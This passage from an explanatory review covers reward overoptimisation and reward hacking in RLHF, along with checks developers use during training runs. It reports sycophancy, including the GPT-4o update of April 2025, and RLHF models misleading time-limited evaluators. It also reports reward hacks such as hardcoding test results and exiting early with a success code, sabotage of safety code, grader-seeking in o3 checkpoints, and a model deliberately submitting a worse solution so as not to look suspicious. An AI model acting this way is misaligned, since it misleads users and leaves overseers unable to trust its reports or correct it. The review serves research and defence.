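The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The curve had half the error of a quadratic. Correcting the objective for response length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the decline can begin before training completes one pass over the data. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, though each round helps less than the last.

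Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

They treat training as picking one item from a large pool whose true scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For any $t > 0$, a policy whose divergence is at most $K$ can gain at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. Choosing $t$ to minimise this bound gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which is the square-root growth at the start of Gao's curves. The number of comparisons also limits the gain, because $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $n$ draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by only about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$.

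The benefit of more data therefore grows very slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 12%. The useful amount of divergence also grows only with the logarithm of the data, so a developer with ten times the comparisons can let the divergence rise by only about 2.3. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97–99% of the variation. They used best-of-N sampling and a direct reweighting of the policy's responses, so the rule still needs testing on PPO or GRPO runs.

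### When people prefer the wrong answer

In all of those experiments the gold score is correct by definition, but human ratings can be wrong, and a reward model that matched them perfectly would reproduce their errors.

Sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear, is the best-documented case. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five commercial assistants. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In the human comparisons used to train such models, agreement with the user's stated views was among the strongest predictors of which response people chose. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored a sycophantic response higher than a plain correction of a misconception 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake helpfully usually scored higher than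 the sycophantic response, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time.

Users also prefer sycophantic responses. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that eleven models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than humans did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated its responses higher in quality and were more willing to use it again.

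#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had this problem with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It finished releasing an update to the model on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that increased sycophancy. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Memory of earlier conversations may have made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

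A hypothetical example shows how a useful signal, such as user ratings, can lead training to favour flattery over honesty. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.8. If user ratings get 20% of the weight and the main reward gets the rest, the honest answer scores higher, 0.84 to 0.72. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.68. The order reverses when the weight on user ratings passes one third, but the training curve wouldn't show the change because the combined score keeps going up.

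Standard evaluations before release looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and relied on the positive test results. It has since called this the wrong decision, and it promised to add such an evaluation and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user tests look positive. Testing a model with users after training it on user ratings is close to measuring the training reward a second time, so the user test was unlikely to catch sycophancy.

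#### Answers that persuade without being right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used questions that do have correct answers, and gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers about a long text or solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, the models convinced these evaluators more often but were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write hard-to-read programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

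Nobody had trained the models to deceive. If an evaluator can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, both get the same reward, and training will make the wrong one more common if it is easier to produce. The short time limit probably made the effect larger. But commercial labellers also work under time limits, and some tasks are too hard to check in any realistic amount of time.

### When a program gives the score

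A policy can't raise its score from a verifier through flattery, but it can still find ways to pass without doing the task. Reward hacking in programming is usually mundane. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives the examples of writing the expected test results directly into the code, training on the test set and downplaying problems. During an evaluation, the research organisation METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hiding exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests.

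Hacks can also affect how a model behaves on other tasks. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues). The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing possible hacks, then trained it in real programming environments they knew to be vulnerable. One hack ended the test program early with a code that signals success. Once the model was hacking regularly, it also behaved worse on tests unrelated to programming scores, for example by cooperating with malicious users. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

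Ordinary RLHF on chat prompts fixed the model's behaviour in chat but left much of the misbehaviour on agentic tasks. Saying in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable in this setting worked better. The model hacked just as much, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The likely explanation is that hacking against instructions teaches the model that it is the kind of system that cheats, while permitted hacking doesn't. It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary training, because the researchers deliberately made the hacks easy to find. Later work by Dubiński and colleagues found that such prompts can still have undesirable side effects.

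The direct remedy is to stop hacks from earning reward. Z.ai describes a filter for hacks in GLM-5.2's training. The weakness of any such filter is that the policy trains on whatever gets through. If the filter catches every copy of a common hack but misses a rare one, training reinforces only the rare hack, which then becomes more common. The catch rate at the start of a run is therefore not a reliable predictor of the catch rate at the end.

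### What training selects for

A model may do a task because its developers want it done or because the grader will approve. Its behaviour is identical in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish the two. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

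The method tests whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its users' by changing the model's beliefs about what each prefers. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one Python style and users prefer the opposite. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies then write code in the style their documents say the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. The documents have to describe both preferences, because a model given only the grader's tends to assume that users want the same thing. The method gave the right answer on models that the researchers had trained to please a known party.

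Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied it to checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader on average, while conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little. A second test made the model choose between finishing a task and keeping a promise to be honest.

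| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The model from late in training could keep its promise, and did so when it expected honesty to be rewarded. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to hack its tests raised its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. This fits Anthropic's finding that hacking spreads beyond the tasks where the model learned it.

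This result calls for caution because it comes from unfinished checkpoints rather than a model that OpenAI released, and the trend varied between tasks. The fine-tuning also made the early model more honest under both beliefs, so the documents do more than change one belief. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training with verifiable rewards, and found no such effect. That was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it does suggest that training with verifiable rewards doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

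#### Trait Selection Decomposition

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for studying why a trait appears in one training run and not another. It measures the training pressures that make the trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, report that the framework holds across several training pipelines and models.

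The KL-regularised objective allows a simple calculation in the same spirit. Its best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{s r}$, where $s = 1/\beta$ measures how hard training pushes on the reward. Let $q$ be the share of responses that have some trait. Differentiating with respect to $s$ gives

$$\frac{dq}{ds} = \mathrm{Cov}(\text{trait}, r) = q(1-q)\left( \bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}} \right)$$

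A trait spreads if the responses that have it score higher on average, even if the trait doesn't cause the higher score and nobody wanted it. Its growth rate includes the factor $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of responses with the trait, so a rare trait spreads slowly at first and then accelerates. A chart of a new bad habit can therefore look flat for most of a run.

The variety of the training tasks may also matter. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, and with enough variety it becomes the dominant strategy however rare it was at first. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a strategy's odds grow by a factor of $e$ for every 100 updates in which it earns extra reward. In one environment, 1% of responses start out using a narrow trick that works only there, and 0.01% start out reasoning about the grader, which works in every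 environment. After 1,000 updates in that environment alone, both have grown by $e^{10}$, and the trick is still 100 times as common. If the 1,000 updates are instead spread evenly over ten environments, the trick grows by only $e$, and reasoning about the grader becomes about 80 times as common as the trick.

If real training behaves this way, the result is worrying, because varied training is also the standard advice for making a model generalise well. Doing the task properly also works across environments, though. The calculation favours reasoning about the grader over narrow tricks, but favours it over doing the task properly only where the grader gives it a higher score.

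### Does the choice of optimiser matter?

No published experiment seems to train the same policy with PPO and with a group-based method on the same flawed reward, then compare real quality at equal proxy scores. The closest is Gao and colleagues' comparison of PPO with best-of-N. PPO drifted much further from the starting policy for the same gain, but the two methods looked similar when gold score was plotted against proxy score, with PPO peaking slightly higher. DPO follows the same curve, so the flaw in the reward probably matters more than the choice of algorithm.

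The details of a method could still change how quickly a policy finds a flaw. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may speed this up, because it enlarges the advantage of a rare success. If 15 of 16 attempts at a hard problem fail without cheating and one passes by cheating, the division makes the cheating attempt's advantage about four times as large. With a learned reward, the division also magnifies trivial differences. If four responses score 2.00, 2.01, 2.01 and 2.02, the best one gets an advantage of 1.41, as large as it could get if it were much better than the others.

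A critic poses a different risk because it may help the policy learn a hack faster. Once the critic has learned to recognise how a successful hack begins, it can give credit to exactly the tokens that start it. Nobody appears to have measured either effect. Faster optimisers in general reach the overrated responses sooner, which is how Qi and colleagues explained the late decline of their DPPO run.

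### Checks during a run

**Human ratings of new responses.** People compare responses from the current checkpoint with those from an earlier one, without knowing which is which. With 400 comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is about 2.5 percentage points. Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed reference and subtracting the win rates is less precise, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. Wen and colleagues' results are a reason to include some prompts with known answers. If raters' approval rises on those prompts but accuracy doesn't, the policy is learning to persuade raters.

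A second score can help check whether behaviour has improved, but only if training never uses it. It can come from another reward model or, with a verifier, from a set of hidden tests. If the pass rate climbs from 70% to 85% on the tests used in training but only from 65% to 66% on the hidden ones, that suggests reward hacking. A second reward model is only useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. One trained on the same comparisons will score flattery just as highly, so using different labellers matters more than using a different network.

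The highest-scoring responses are worth reading because a new trick shows up there first, while it is still too rare to stand out in the averages. Also worth reading are the responses on which the two reward models disagree most and the first successes on problems the policy had never solved. Logs of an agent's actions can reveal more than its answers. The o3 checkpoints opened or searched for grading scripts in up to a third of samples on some tests. Readers may still miss a hack that is built to look ordinary. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct labels without permission and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

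Developers can save checkpoints regularly and keep the one with the best independent score rather than the one with the highest reward. On Gao's curve, stopping at half the divergence where the independent score peaks loses only 5% of the gain, so developers can reasonably stop when that score levels off, without waiting for it to fall. DeepSeek did something similar by using its learned reward models only in the last 400 updates of R1's training.

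None of these would necessarily have caught the GPT-4o problem, since people liked the model. To catch it, developers need tests for specific behaviours they don't want, such as agreeing with a false claim, but they can only test for behaviours someone has thought of. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also recommends using adversarial prompts and safety tests alongside human ratings.

### Which faults can RLHF fix?

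In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divided the method's known problems into tractable ones, which better practice within RLHF could solve, and fundamental ones, whose solution has to come from outside RLHF.

| Problem | Casper and colleagues' verdict | Evidence discussed here |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers make careless mistakes | tractable | clearer criteria raise agreement |
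| Reward models generalise badly from correct labels | tractable | more data helps, but very slowly |
| Training reduces variety | tractable | a stronger KL penalty preserves more of it |
| People can't judge hard tasks well | fundamental | evaluators accepted more wrong answers after RLHF |
| One reward can't represent people who disagree | fundamental | Bradley-Terry scores average over opposing tastes |
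| Optimising an imperfect reward leads to hacking | fundamental | the gold score rises, then falls |
| A policy can fail in new situations even if every reward was right | fundamental | o3's honesty depended on what it thought the grader rewarded |

The list has held up well, though "fundamental" can sound more final than the evidence warrants. Overoptimisation follows from any imperfect reward, but it is gradual, and a developer who stops training in time keeps most of the benefit. Disagreement between people limits how well a single model with a single reward can work, and most products are still built that way. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. Separate reward models for different groups would ease this, but each could then lead the model to flatter its own group.

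The dispute is mostly about the fourth row. Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, accepted in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that people would not be able to evaluate everything a powerful model does. He saw RLHF as a first step that better forms of oversight would build on, for example by giving evaluators AI assistance. There is some evidence that such assistance helps. In OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024), reviewers compared human critiques of code with those from a model trained with RLHF to write them, and preferred the model's 63% of the time on naturally occurring errors. People working with the model also invented fewer problems than the model did alone.

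The assistant used to check the model also learns from human approval, so it could become persuasive in the same way as the model. Verifiers avoid this problem on tasks where they apply. The problem in the last row of the table is harder, because no improvement to the reward addresses it. A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one get the same score on every training task that the grader judges correctly, so training on those tasks does not favour the well-intentioned model.
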